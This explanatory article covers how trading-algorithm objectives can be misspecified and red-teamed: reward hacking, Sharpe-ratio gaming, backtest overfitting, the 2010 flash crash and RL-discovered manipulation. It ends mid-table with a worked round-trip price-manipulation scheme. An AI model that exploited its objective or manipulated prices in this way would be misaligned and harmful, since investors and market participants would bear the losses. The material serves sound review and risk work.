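# Reviewing and red-teaming a trading algorithm's objective before it trades real money

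## How an algorithmic trading system works and when capital is put at risk

Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of shares, futures, currencies and other financial instruments by computer programs that automatically set at least some details of each order. Such a program has an objective function, a quantity that its builders set it to minimise or maximise, such as the cost of carrying out a purchase or profit less a penalty for risk. If that quantity leaves out something the owners care about, the program can score well while losing a client's money or breaking market rules. Reviewing the objective means having people other than the builders compare it with what the firm wants. Red-teaming means deliberately searching for inputs that make the system fail, including inputs that an outsider could plant for gain. Both are most useful before the system trades real money, so it is important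 to identify exactly when that trading starts.

According to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's financial markets supervisor, trading is algorithmic if a computer determines any one parameter of an order: whether to send it, when, at what price, in what quantity, or how to manage it afterwards. This holds even if a trader approves each order by hand. The definition excludes software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, as long as the execution isn't algorithmic either, and routers that only choose the venue.

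### One decision, from data to venue

*From Deep Learning to LLMs* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI in quantitative investment, divides the work into data processing, prediction, portfolio optimisation and order execution. Suppose a fund holds 2,000 shares of a company, each trading at about 100 dollars, and the company announces a large contract. The fund's software collects the news story along with recent prices and accounts, cleans them, and turns them into numbers. A forecasting model uses those numbers to estimate an expected price rise of 0.8 per cent.

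The investor's objective enters at the third step, where an optimiser uses the forecasts to compute the holdings that maximise, for example, risk-adjusted expected return within limits on volatility or concentration. Here it computes a target of 3,000 shares. A learned policy, which is a rule produced by machine learning that turns inputs into actions, can do the same job. *FinRL-X* (2026), a modular trading framework, accepts either an optimiser or a learned policy at this step. It then applies a timing adjustment and a risk overlay that scales total exposure according to market volatility. In such a system, the final holding can differ from the optimiser's target, so a reviewer cannot determine it from the optimiser's formula alone.

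The fund needs 1,000 more shares. An execution algorithm decides how to buy them, and might split the full order, called the parent order, into five child orders of 200 shares. Each child order passes through a pre-trade control and goes to a venue, such as a stock exchange, which matches it with somebody else's order. A monitoring module then measures the results. Cao and colleagues note that this module may feed back into the optimiser by adding constraints or adjusting the objective function itself, so an objective can change after somebody has approved it.

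Firms can use machine learning at any of these points. ESMA describes firms that use reinforcement learning, neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional code then turns into orders, often with no human in between.

A pre-trade control is an automatic check that blocks or flags an order before it reaches the market. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6 and kept in UK law, governs how investment firms organise, test and control algorithmic trading. It lists the standard pre-trade controls. Price collars stop orders outside a set price range. Other controls cap an order's value, its volume, and the number of messages a firm sends. After a set number of repeated executions, an execution throttle disables a strategy until a staff member turns it back on. If the invented fund caps orders at 150,000 dollars, the cap allows its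 1,000-share purchase but stops a faulty order for 100,000 shares.

ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader can't override, from soft blocks, which warn at a lower threshold and let the trader proceed. It also expects firms to check the parent order and the running total of child orders, because a program stuck in a loop can send any number of small orders that each pass. These checks cover only price, size and frequency, so they don't stop a badly conceived trade of ordinary size at an ordinary price.

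Limits can also sit inside the objective as a penalty for risk, but the algorithm can then exceed them when the expected profit outweighs the penalty, which a block would prevent. *AutoQuant* (2025), a framework for tuning strategies in cryptocurrency futures, intentionally keeps its post-deployment guard separate from the optimisation objective.

### The order book, the spread and market impact

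Many venues run on an order book, the list of waiting buy and sell orders at each price. *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010) defines its vocabulary. A limit order waits in the book at its stated price, while a market order matches immediately with orders already there. The bid is the highest price of any waiting buy order, and the ask is the lowest price of any waiting sell order. The spread is the gap between the bid and the ask, and the mid-price is halfway between them. Most venues fill the best-priced orders first and, at equal prices, the earliest order first.

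*Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates the terms with a bid of 100.00 and an ask of 100.50. The quantities below and the prices beyond these two are invented to fit the example. The half-dollar spread is wide for a heavily traded share, but it makes the arithmetic easy.

| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 100.70 | 600 |
| Sell | 100.60 | 300 |
| Sell | 100.50 | 200 |
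| Buy | 100.00 | 250 |
| Buy | 99.90 | 400 |
| Buy | 99.80 | 500 |

The mid-price is 100.25. Suppose the fund buys its 1,000 shares all at once. It buys 200 at 100.50, 300 at 100.60 and 500 at 100.70, and pays 100,630 dollars, or 100.63 a share. The ask is now 100.70 and the mid-price 100.35. If the fund immediately sold all the shares to the waiting buyers, it would receive 99,890 dollars and lose 740, though nothing about the company had changed. If the forecast was right and the whole book shifts up by 0.8 per cent before the fund sells, the fund receives about 800 dollars more and makes a profit of about 60.

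An order can move prices without trading. A new buy order at 100.10 raises the bid to 100.10 and the mid-price to 100.30, and its owner can cancel it a moment later. One unfilled order can therefore change the input to any system that uses the mid-price.

Market impact is the change in price caused by one's own orders. Some of it is the mechanical eating through the book just described, and some comes from other traders adding or withdrawing orders in response. Splitting a large order gives sellers time to refill the book. Even so, the total size leaves a trace, and researchers have found a fairly regular pattern in it, the square-root law:

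I / σ = c × √(Q / V)

Here I is the average price move, σ the share's daily volatility, Q the quantity bought or sold, V the day's trading volume, and c a constant. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested this formula on the record of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They fitted the exponent separately for 2,299 stock samples and found an average of 0.489. Based on simulations, they attribute nearly all the scatter around one half to limited sample size. With their average constant of 0.84, buying one per cent of the day's volume in a share with daily volatility of 2 per cent would move the price by about 0.17 per cent, and buying four per cent would move it by about 0.34 per cent. The larger order moves the price twice as far on four times as many shares, so its impact cost is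 roughly eight times as high.

Evidence from Apple shares on Nasdaq also supports the square-root law. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) covers 178 trading days and finds that a square root fits better than a straight line or a logarithm. The data came from an anonymous feed that didn't show which orders belonged together, so the study had to reconstruct parent orders. It also fixed the exponent at one half when calibrating the law. The constant was 0.69 before correction for bias and 0.34 after, so a firm could have the right shape for its cost curve and still be wrong about the level by a factor of two.

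### Three kinds of system, and where the objective sits

An execution algorithm carries out an order that somebody else has decided to place. Its objective is usually an instruction, such as to buy 1,000 shares before the close at an average price near the market's volume-weighted average.

A market maker posts a buy order and a sell order at the same time and earns the spread when both fill. In the book above, buying 100 shares at 100.00 and selling them at 100.50 earns 50 dollars. If only the buy order fills and the mid-price then drops by a dollar, the market maker holds 100 shares at a loss of 75 dollars. Gould and colleagues describe this risk of unwanted inventory and also adverse selection, the risk of trading with people who know more about the asset's value. A market maker's objective has to balance income from the spread against both risks. The objective can be a formula or a reward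 from which the system learns how to quote.

The invented fund runs the third kind, a strategy that chooses its own positions. Its objective covers what to own and how much risk to take, so an error in it can do the most damage. A firm may well run all three kinds together, with the position-taking strategy sending parent orders to an execution algorithm.

Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. In an execution task, for example, the program observes a state at each step (shares left to buy, minutes left, the current spread) and takes an action, such as sending an order for 200 shares. It then receives a reward, perhaps the negative of the amount it paid above the starting price. A training algorithm repeats this many thousands of times, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the total reward over the whole sequence. An expensive purchase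 now can therefore raise the total if it avoids a worse one later. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) notes that "reward function" is this field's usual term for an objective function, and that designers generally build rewards to be maximised, whereas other methods minimise an error. The live program may contain only the trained policy, so a reviewer who wants to see the reward function may have to ask for the training code.

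The objective can also be part of the process that selects the program. *MadEvolve* (2026) uses language models to generate and improve trading code. It holds the forecast fixed and judges changes to execution and portfolio algorithms directly on profit or on the Sharpe ratio (average return above a risk-free rate, divided by volatility). Any measure used to choose which version to keep is an objective, even if it isn't in the trading code. The same is true when a developer runs fifty backtests and keeps the best one.

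When a language model does the trading, its objective may be a prompt such as "grow the account steadily and avoid large losses". Anybody can read the prompt, but it doesn't specify how much growth to give up for a given amount of steadiness, so that trade-off depends on how the model behaves in each trade. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) classes such a prompted workflow as reinforcement learning only if it has an explicit objective for learning over a sequence of decisions. The distinction is useful in a review because rewriting a prompt changes an instruction, whereas changing a reward requires retraining the policy.

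### From research to real money

Firms differ in how they name and order the stages before full deployment. A typical sequence looks like this.

| Stage | What happens | Main thing still unknown | Trading capital at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Developers look for signals and choose models | Whether a signal leads to positions the firm can hold | No |
| Backtest | The strategy runs on historical data with assumed costs | Costs outside the model, results on new data | No |
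| Simulation | The system trades in an artificial market, including a stressed one | Whether real traders would respond the same way | No |
| Paper trading | The system reads live data and records orders without sending them | Real fills and operational losses | No |
| Small live pilot | The system sends real orders within tight limits | Costs and behaviour at larger size | Yes, for the first time |
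| Full deployment | The system trades at its intended size | Whether performance lasts | Yes |

A backtest replays a strategy on historical data, so its prices don't respond to the fund's own orders. A developer who assumes that every trade fills at the mid-price would book a gain of about 800 dollars on the purchase above, but filling it from the order book left a gain of about 60. Zhu and Cai subtract fees, spread, impact, delay, financing and venue charges from the gross return, and they warn that a result described as "net" accounts only for the costs included in the model. Paper trading removes hindsight, since the orders are recorded before the outcome, but it doesn't test real fills. Zhu and Cai reviewed public research up to the end of August 2026 and found few audited live records, and no general AI method shown to earn lasting excess returns after costs across market conditions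 and at scale. Proprietary systems may do better, but a firm still has little reason to treat a strong backtest as close to proof.

Capital is first at risk when the system gains a connection that can send orders to a trading venue, whatever the stage is called. A paper-trading system can lose real money if someone switches on live order routing by mistake. The European Commission therefore requires most pre-deployment tests to run in an environment separate from production. Its definition of the production environment includes order routing, market data and risk controls as well as the trading software.

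Firms usually move to live trading gradually. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade on their own account and found that they introduced algorithms in phases. It describes small pilot trades, closely examined by staff, as good practice. How much a pilot can lose depends much more on the limits that software enforces than on the amount the firm intended to risk. A budget of 10,000 dollars gives little protection if the program can borrow, sell short or repeat an order indefinitely. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to cap the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the positions and the number of venues before an algorithm goes live.

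A strategy can also make money in the pilot but lose money when the firm scales up, because larger orders move the price more. Under the square-root law, orders at a hundredth of the intended size have about a tenth of the price impact per share.

### Who is involved

Developers build and test the system, and traders run it and watch it during the day. Risk management sets limits on what the firm can lose, compliance checks the system against market rules, and internal audit examines whether the others did their work. Senior management designates the person who authorises deployment. ESMA expects trading, risk management and compliance to set the pre-trade controls together, with technical support from IT. It also wants people who don't answer to the trader to monitor live trading as a second check. ESMA does not consider the head of a trading desk or an IT department independent of that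 desk's traders.

At some of the firms the FCA reviewed, compliance staff knew too little about algorithmic trading to question how the systems behaved, while at others they pressed developers hard before deployment. Many of the firms kept a detailed inventory that named an owner for each algorithm and described its objective in words. By "objective", the FCA means the algorithm's intended behaviour. A reviewer also has to read the formula, reward or prompt that the algorithm actually runs on, because the description records only what the firm hopes the algorithm will do.

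## What an objective function says and what it leaves out

The description of an algorithm's objective in a firm's inventory can differ from the formula in its code for years without anybody noticing, because the two lead to the same trades on most days. The intended objective is what the firm or client wants the system to achieve, including what it must not do. The coded objective is the formula, reward or instruction that the system is given. Suppose a fund wants steady growth and no single loss large enough to drive its investors away, and its developers code this as "pick the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio over the past three years". Most strategies would rate similarly on both objectives, but one that makes small, regular gains and loses a quarter of its capital every few years could score well on the coded objective and fail the intended one. A program that tries enough strategies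 will probably find one like that. This gap between the coded and intended objectives, which optimisation can exploit, is called reward misspecification.

An objective ranks the outcomes a system can reach, and a limit rules some of them out. A cap of 3,000 shares stops the fund's program from holding 3,001, but within the cap the program still pursues whatever outcome its objective ranks highest. If the objective is wrong, the limit restricts the damage but doesn't correct the error.

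Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), list algorithmic trading among the uses of AI in which unintended outcomes can be catastrophic, and they give the gap an exact form. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a coded objective hackable if a change in the system's behavior can raise its expected reward under that objective while lowering it under the intended one. The paper gives the example of a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms. If the robot earns a reward for the attic and the bedroom, it can never raise its score by doing a worse job overall. If it earns a reward for the attic only, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though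 the owner would prefer the two rooms. As a rule of thumb, a designer can safely leave details out as long as their combined value is no greater than that of any single detail that stays in. Trading objectives easily fail this test, because the things a developer is most likely to leave out are rare events such as a crash or a fine, and one of these can cost more than years of ordinary gains.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, two reward functions are safe from hacking only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This definition of safety is very strict. A single pair of policies ranked in opposite orders makes the functions hackable, even if no training run would ever reach those policies, and Skalse and colleagues leave open whether a hackable objective can be safe enough when a system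 optimises it only a little. A reviewer can therefore assume that some bad strategy outscores some good one, and spend the time finding out which bad strategies do and how easily the optimiser could reach them.

### Four common formulas

Mean-variance utility is a standard choice for a system that picks its own positions:

U = μ − λσ²

Here μ is the expected return, σ² is the variance of returns, and λ sets how much return the investor will give up to avoid risk. If a fund puts a multiple w of its capital into one strategy, its utility is wμ − λw²σ², which is highest at w = μ / (2λσ²). A strategy with an expected monthly return of 1.0 per cent and a standard deviation of 2.0 per cent gets all of the capital when λ is 12.5.

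The formula penalises unusually good months as much as unusually bad ones. A rare, very large loss counts only by adding to the variance, and only if it is in the data. Both μ and σ² are estimates, so an optimiser that compares hundreds of assets will favour those with an overestimated μ or an underestimated σ².

In the same notation, with r as the risk-free rate, the Sharpe ratio is

S = (μ − r) / σ

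Multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by the square root of 12 gives the annual figure. Because it is a ratio, it doesn't measure the size of a fund's positions. A fund that borrows to double its position doubles both its excess return and its standard deviation, so its Sharpe ratio stays the same, ignoring the extra cost of borrowing. The order of returns doesn't affect the ratio either. Six bad months scattered over five years give the same ratio as six in a row, although six in a row might force the fund to close.

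For execution, Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss proposed in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (2001) that a trader should minimise

E[C] + λ × Var[C]

where C is the cost of completing the order, measured against the price at the start. Trading fast raises the expected cost through market impact. Trading slowly leaves more shares exposed to price changes, which raises the variance. The fund's purchase of 1,000 shares shows the trade-off. Buying everything at once cost 100,630 dollars, which is 380 more than the same shares at the mid-price. Suppose instead that the program buys 200 shares at a time and the book refills completely in between. It then pays 100.50 each time, and the cost is only 250 dollars. But 800 shares wait through the first interval, then 600, 400 and 200. If the price moves by about 20 cents per interval, the variance of the cost is 0.2² × (800² + 600² + 400²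 + 200²), or 48,000, which is a standard deviation of about 219 dollars. Waiting saves 130 dollars on average, so the patient schedule scores better as long as λ is below 130 / 48,000, or about 0.0027.

With impact proportional to trading speed, Almgren and Chriss derive a smooth schedule. The number of shares left at time t is

x(t) = X × sinh(κ(T − t)) / sinh(κT)

X is the whole order and T is the deadline. The urgency κ rises with λ and with volatility, and falls as fast trading becomes more expensive. When κ is high, most of the trading happens near the start.

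The objective takes the order as given, so it doesn't measure whether the order is a good idea. It also has no term for losses the trading causes elsewhere, such as on the fund's other holdings of the same share. The basic version fixes volatility and liquidity in advance, so the schedule doesn't change if half the sellers leave the order book at noon.

A market maker's objective typically combines profit with a penalty for inventory. One simple version, calculated at each step, is

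R = ΔW − φq²

W is cash plus the value of the inventory at the mid-price, q is the number of shares held, and φ sets the strength of the penalty. In the order book described earlier, a market maker that buys 100 shares at 100.00 with the mid-price at 100.25 gains 25 dollars on paper. With φ at 0.001, the penalty is 10 dollars, so the purchase is worth making. Buying a second hundred would gain another 25 dollars but raise the penalty by 30 dollars, to 40. The program should therefore lower its bid or stop buying for a while. *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* uses a different penalty, which reduces the gains from holding inventory but not the losses, so the program has less reason to bet on price moves.

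An inventory penalty treats 100 shares of a stock with a stable price like 100 shares of a volatile one unless the developer adjusts φ. It also leaves out what other desks at the firm hold. The profit term has a more important gap, because it counts a dollar gained by pushing the mid-price with one's own orders the same as a dollar earned from the spread, and a learning system can discover how to push the price. None of the four formulas contains a term for breaking a market rule.

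### How the Sharpe ratio can pick the wrong strategy

Suppose the fund must choose between two strategies and the risk-free rate is zero. Strategy A earns 1.0 per cent a month on average with a standard deviation of 2.0 per cent. Its annual Sharpe ratio is 1.0 / 2.0 × √12, or 1.73. Strategy B earns 1.2 per cent in 98 per cent of months and loses 25 per cent in the other 2 per cent, plus random noise of 0.5 per cent.

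B's true average return is 0.98 × 1.2 − 0.02 × 25, or about 0.68 per cent a month. The occasional crash raises its standard deviation to 3.7 per cent, so its true annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.63. A is better on all of these measures. But the fund has only a 36-month backtest, and the chance that 36 months pass without a crash is 0.98³⁶, or 48 per cent. In that case B appears to earn 1.2 per cent a month with a standard deviation of only 0.5 per cent, which gives a Sharpe ratio of about 8.3, and a program that maximises backtest performance picks B.

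The sample has about a 36 per cent chance of containing exactly one crash, in which case B's measured Sharpe ratio is a little under 0.4. With two or more crashes, B loses money. So no 36-month backtest gives a figure close to the true 0.63. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one crash, the fund would need 149 months of data, or more than twelve years, and would have to assume that the market hadn't changed over that time.

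| Measure | A | B, backtest without a crash | B, true figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.68% |
| Standard deviation | 2.0% | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.73 | 8.3 | 0.63 |
| Best position under mean-variance utility, as a multiple of capital (λ = 12.5) | 1.0 | 19.2 | 0.2 |
| Goetzmann measure, per year (ρ = 3) | 11.2% | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The fourth row shows that a ban on borrowing reduces the loss from a crash but doesn't stop the optimiser from choosing B. If the fund may borrow freely, an optimiser with the crash-free figures would put 19.2 times the fund's capital into B, and the first crash would lose 480 per cent of that capital. A ban on borrowing cuts the loss to 25 per cent, but the optimiser still puts all of the capital into B, even if it may mix the two strategies.

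The financial economist Andrew Lo gave a similar example using real market prices in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (2001). His imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners, sold put options on the S&P 500 share index. The seller of such an option collects a fee and has to pay the buyer if the index falls below an agreed level. In a simulation of the years 1992 to 1999, the fund collected fees in most months and had a Sharpe ratio about twice that of the index. It needed no forecasting skill to do this, because it was selling insurance against a crash in a period without a severe one. An optimiser given option prices and told to maximise the Sharpe ratio could easily arrive at the same trade.

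William Goetzmann and three co-authors studied the problem more generally in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007). "Manipulation" here means gaming the measure, not the market. They showed that a manager with no information can raise the expected Sharpe ratio by selling options, and also by taking less risk after a lucky start and more after an unlucky one. They proposed a replacement:

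Θ = 1 / ((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln( average of [(1 + return) / (1 + risk-free return)]^(1 − ρ) )

Δt is the length of a period in years and ρ is the investor's aversion to risk. The result is roughly the certain yearly return, above the risk-free rate, that such an investor would accept in place of the risky one. When ρ is 3, large losses weigh heavily because the formula averages the inverse square of each period's growth factor. A month at −25 per cent contributes 1.78 to that average, while a month at +1.2 per cent contributes 0.98.

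The measure puts A well ahead on the true figures, at 11.2 per cent a year against 4.5 for B, but it still ranks B higher on the crash-free backtest, at 14.3 per cent. A better formula helps only when the bad outcome is in the data or the reviewer adds it by hand. A reviewer would learn more from seeing in the positions that the fund had sold crash insurance than from any statistic computed on those 36 months.

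### The best of many backtests

B looks good because one rare event happens to be missing. Luck can also make a strategy look better than it is if a developer tries enough of them. A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but the ratio measured over one year varies around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1. The best of 1,000 independent strategies with no skill will have a measured ratio of about 3.2 on average, and the best of fifty will have about 2.2.

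More data helps slowly, because the scatter shrinks with the square root of the number of years. Over three years, the best of 1,000 strategies with no skill still reaches a Sharpe ratio of about 1.9, which is higher than the 1.73 of strategy A, which has real skill. A developer who reports only the winner's Sharpe ratio leaves out how many candidates lost, which is the number a reader most needs.

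The deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado introduced in a 2014 paper of that name, corrects for this. It starts from S₀, the Sharpe ratio that the best of N skill-less strategies would show on average, and asks how convincingly the observed ratio S exceeds it:

DSR = Φ[ (S − S₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃S + (γ₄ − 1)S² / 4) ]

S and S₀ are ratios per period, not per year, and T is the number of periods. γ₃ is the skewness of the returns, which is negative if large losses are more common than large gains, and γ₄ is the kurtosis, which is high if extreme returns of either sign are common. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the answer lies between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means luck and selection would rarely produce such a result, and a value of 0.5 means the winner did only as well as the best of N strategies with no skill would do on average.

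Strategy A's backtest has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.5 over 36 months. If returns are normally distributed, the same backtest gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.997 if the developer tested nothing else, about 0.91 if A was the best of ten independent attempts, and about 0.41 if A was the best of 1,000.

The correction works only if N counts every version tried, including those that a developer deleted and those that an automated search generated and dropped. Attempts that closely resemble each other count for less than independent ones, so N is partly a matter of judgement. Strategy B passes easily because deflation corrects for too much searching, not for a loss that is missing from the data. Without a crash in the sample, B's returns look normal, its monthly ratio is 2.4, and its deflated ratio is practically 1 even after 1,000 attempts.

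### Rewards designed by trial and error

Developers who use reinforcement learning can also go wrong when designing the reward, because they usually adjust it until the results look right. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to train a program in a small grid world.

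The program had to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It could eat only at the food and only when it wasn't thirsty, and the water was in a different corner. Participants had to choose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A correct choice, available from the start, was 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. But 97 per cent of participants added other rewards to guide the learning, although every algorithm on offer could learn without them.

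Fifty-three per cent of the participants ended up with a reward function that didn't encode the task. Most of these functions worked when the food and water were close together but failed when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, since that seemed better than being both hungry and thirsty. Under that reward, the best policy was to stand at the water and drink until time ran out. According to Booth and colleagues, the main error was misunderstanding what a reward is. Most participants rated how good each situation was separately, but the algorithm maximises the total over all steps, so a small reward it can collect for ever beats a large one that takes effort to reach. A trading reward with a small bonus for every minute in a hedged position could similarly lead a program to hedge everything and never trade again.

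The study also found that rewards can work with one learning algorithm and fail with another. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had dropped a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a fairly generous test for overfitting, since a single better match counts. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well programs trained on them did the real task. When they changed the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, the new ranking was almost uncorrelated with the old one (rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.12). These results suggest that approval of a reward function shouldn't carry over automatically when developers change the algorithm or its settings.

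All of this comes from one toy problem, a grid world with an undisputed measure of success. Trading is harder in one respect, because a fund must first decide whether it cares most about high returns, steady returns or limiting the worst loss.

*The use of Reinforcement Learning in Algorithmic Trading* (Bertašius, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, shows how much that decision can matter in trading. Bertašius trained the same type of learning program and changed only the reward. He used euro–dollar prices in 15-minute steps from January 2022 to May 2025 and kept the last 30 per cent for evaluation. The table gives averages over five training runs for the best version of each reward type, on an account of about 10,000. The drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low.

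| Reward | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in account value | 1.14 | 765 | 9.3% |
| Blend of profit, risk, cost and drawdown | 0.96 | 396 | 6.6% |
| Learned reward ("self-rewarding") | 0.77 | 862 | 6.3% |
| Return adjusted for downside risk (Sortino) | 0.30 | 1,001 | 2.2% |
| Profit compared with an expert's | −0.34 | 1,151 | −3.1% |

Oddly, the risk-adjusted reward led to a worse Sharpe ratio and a larger drawdown than the plain profit reward, possibly because it measured risk over the last 100 steps, or 25 hours of trading, a short and noisy window. The blended reward roughly halved the drawdown compared with plain profit. Its Sharpe ratio was slightly lower, but the spread between runs was 0.28, so the difference could easily be chance.

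The blend also included a charge for trading costs, yet it produced the most active program, averaging 959 trades against 186 for plain profit. The simulation assumed that trades never move the price, so the cost of moving it with those extra trades would appear only once the program traded real money. Bertašius recommends a reward with profit at its core and risk penalties that adapt to conditions. The evidence for that is thin, because he tested only one currency pair and one algorithm. He also kept the best of 50 saved versions from each run, apparently judging them on the evaluation data itself, which brings back the selection problem. The experiment does support the narrower point that putting a risk measure into the reward doesn't guarantee a less risky program.

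### The sell program of 6 May 2010

A trading algorithm's objective can leave out something important even if the algorithm doesn't learn. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a US mutual fund group, later named in the press as Waddell & Reed, set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index, to hedge shares it already owned. The order was worth about $4.1 billion. The main official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes it at length.

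The group used an execution algorithm that was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Other algorithms on the market took price or time into account. According to the CFTC, investors pick an execution algorithm with a few clicks on a drop-down menu.

In a calm market, a volume target is a reasonable stand-in for "sell without disturbing the price", because high volume usually means plenty of buyers. In a panic, the same target can make the algorithm sell faster while the price is falling. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm tries to sell about 900 in the next. If frightened traders then push volume to 30,000, it tries to sell 2,700, regardless of the price. Volume also counts contracts that short-term traders pass back and forth among themselves, so it can rise while the number of buyers who plan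 to hold the contracts falls.

The program started at 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers' waiting orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. The exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. The disruption had spread to individual shares, and over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels.

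The sell program's role in causing the crash is still disputed. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange and had an interest in defending its market, replied a day after the official report. It pointed out that the order made up 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 5 per cent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and that more than half of the program's selling took place while the market was rising. This last point agrees with the official figures, since 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at 2:45. The two sides differ mainly over what an order of this size could do to a market already short of buyers.

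Research partly supports each side. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimate that an order of this size should have lowered prices by 0.61 per cent. Prices actually fell by 5.12 per cent, so size alone explains about an eighth of the fall. They suggest that unusually fast selling may have made the temporary fall worse, and the 9 per cent instruction controlled the speed of selling. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the short-term traders who normally absorb such orders never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of what the program had to sell. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the order book millisecond by millisecond. They conclude that unsettled conditions, together with the size and manner of the sale, are enough to explain the crash. They also conclude that one trader's spoofing, which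 prosecutors had blamed, very probably wasn't the cause. But they warn that nobody can rerun the day, and that analysts don't know how the other algorithms in the market worked.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, give more weight to a breakdown of the trading that normally keeps futures and share prices in line. When that link failed, the seller could rely only on buyers in the futures market. They add that such an event can be extremely costly for the large seller itself. It seems most plausible that the program was one important cause among several and that the same instruction would have done little harm on a quieter day.

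We can judge the instruction without settling that dispute. The algorithm did what its users had told it to do, and nothing in the instruction would have slowed the selling if the price collapsed. A reviewer could have found this beforehand by asking what the program would do if the index fell 5 per cent in four minutes. The remedy is less obvious, because a minimum price would have stopped the selling but might also have left the group without its hedge in a falling market, which the order was meant to prevent. A penalty for trading costs would have let the program weigh the cost of selling against the risk of staying unhedged, provided that it measured liquidity as it traded. The basic Almgren–Chriss schedule would also have kept selling, because it fixes its liquidity assumptions in advance.

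## When maximising profit leads a system to manipulate the market

A sell program that ignores the price loses money for its user, so the user has a reason to fix it. A program that profits by manipulating the market fully meets its coded objective, and its results look like success.

Two kinds of manipulation matter most here. In a pump-and-dump, a trader buys in a way that pushes up the price, then sells to people who bought in response. In spoofing, a trader places orders they intend to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand. Researchers have produced both in simulated markets, but the studies differ a lot in how much of the scheme the researchers gave the program.

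### A round trip that profits from its own price impact

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, study a trader who starts with no shares, trades over T steps and must end with none. Let v be the quantity traded at a step, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. The market price S and the price P that the trader pays or receives are

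S_t = S_{t−1} + f(v_t) + σξ_t

P_t = S_{t−1} + κv_t

Here ξ is random noise that averages zero, and σ is the volatility per step. The κ term is temporary impact, an extra cost that affects only the current trade. The f term is permanent impact, which stays in the price:

f(v) = θ × sign(v) × |v|^δ

When δ is 1, impact is proportional to trade size. When δ is below 1, impact is concave, so doubling a trade less than doubles its effect on the price.

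The round-trip constraint is that v₁ + … + v_T = 0. Since the noise averages zero, any expected profit must come from the trader's own effect on the price. The expected cash flow is

E[X] = −[ Σ f(v_t) × (v_{t+1} + … + v_T) + κ Σ v_t² ]

where the first sum stops at step T − 1. Because all the trades add up to zero, the trades still to come after step t must equal minus the inventory q_t held at that point. The formula therefore simplifies to

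E[X] = Σ f(v_t) × q_t − κ Σ v_t²

The trader gains when a purchase raises the price of the shares already held, loses when a sale lowers it, and pays κ for trading fast.

When price impact is concave, small trades move the price more per share than large ones. With δ at 0.1, one purchase of a unit raises the price by θ, but ten purchases of a tenth of a unit raise it by about 7.9θ. A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases, then sell everything in a few large trades that lower it far less.

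Tsaknaki and colleagues work out the best version of this scheme for a trader who buys at one constant speed and sells at another. With T = 21, δ = 0.1, θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003, the best plan is to buy 0.1836 units at each of the first 18 steps and sell 1.1014 units at each of the last three. The purchases raise the price by 0.00152 in total, and the sales lower it by only 0.00030. Excluding temporary impact, the trader buys on average at 0.00072 above the starting price and sells at 0.00142 above it. The table shows what the same trades would earn under other assumptions (figures rounded).

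| | Concave impact (δ = 0.1) | Linear impact (δ = 1) | No permanent impact |
|---|---|---|---|
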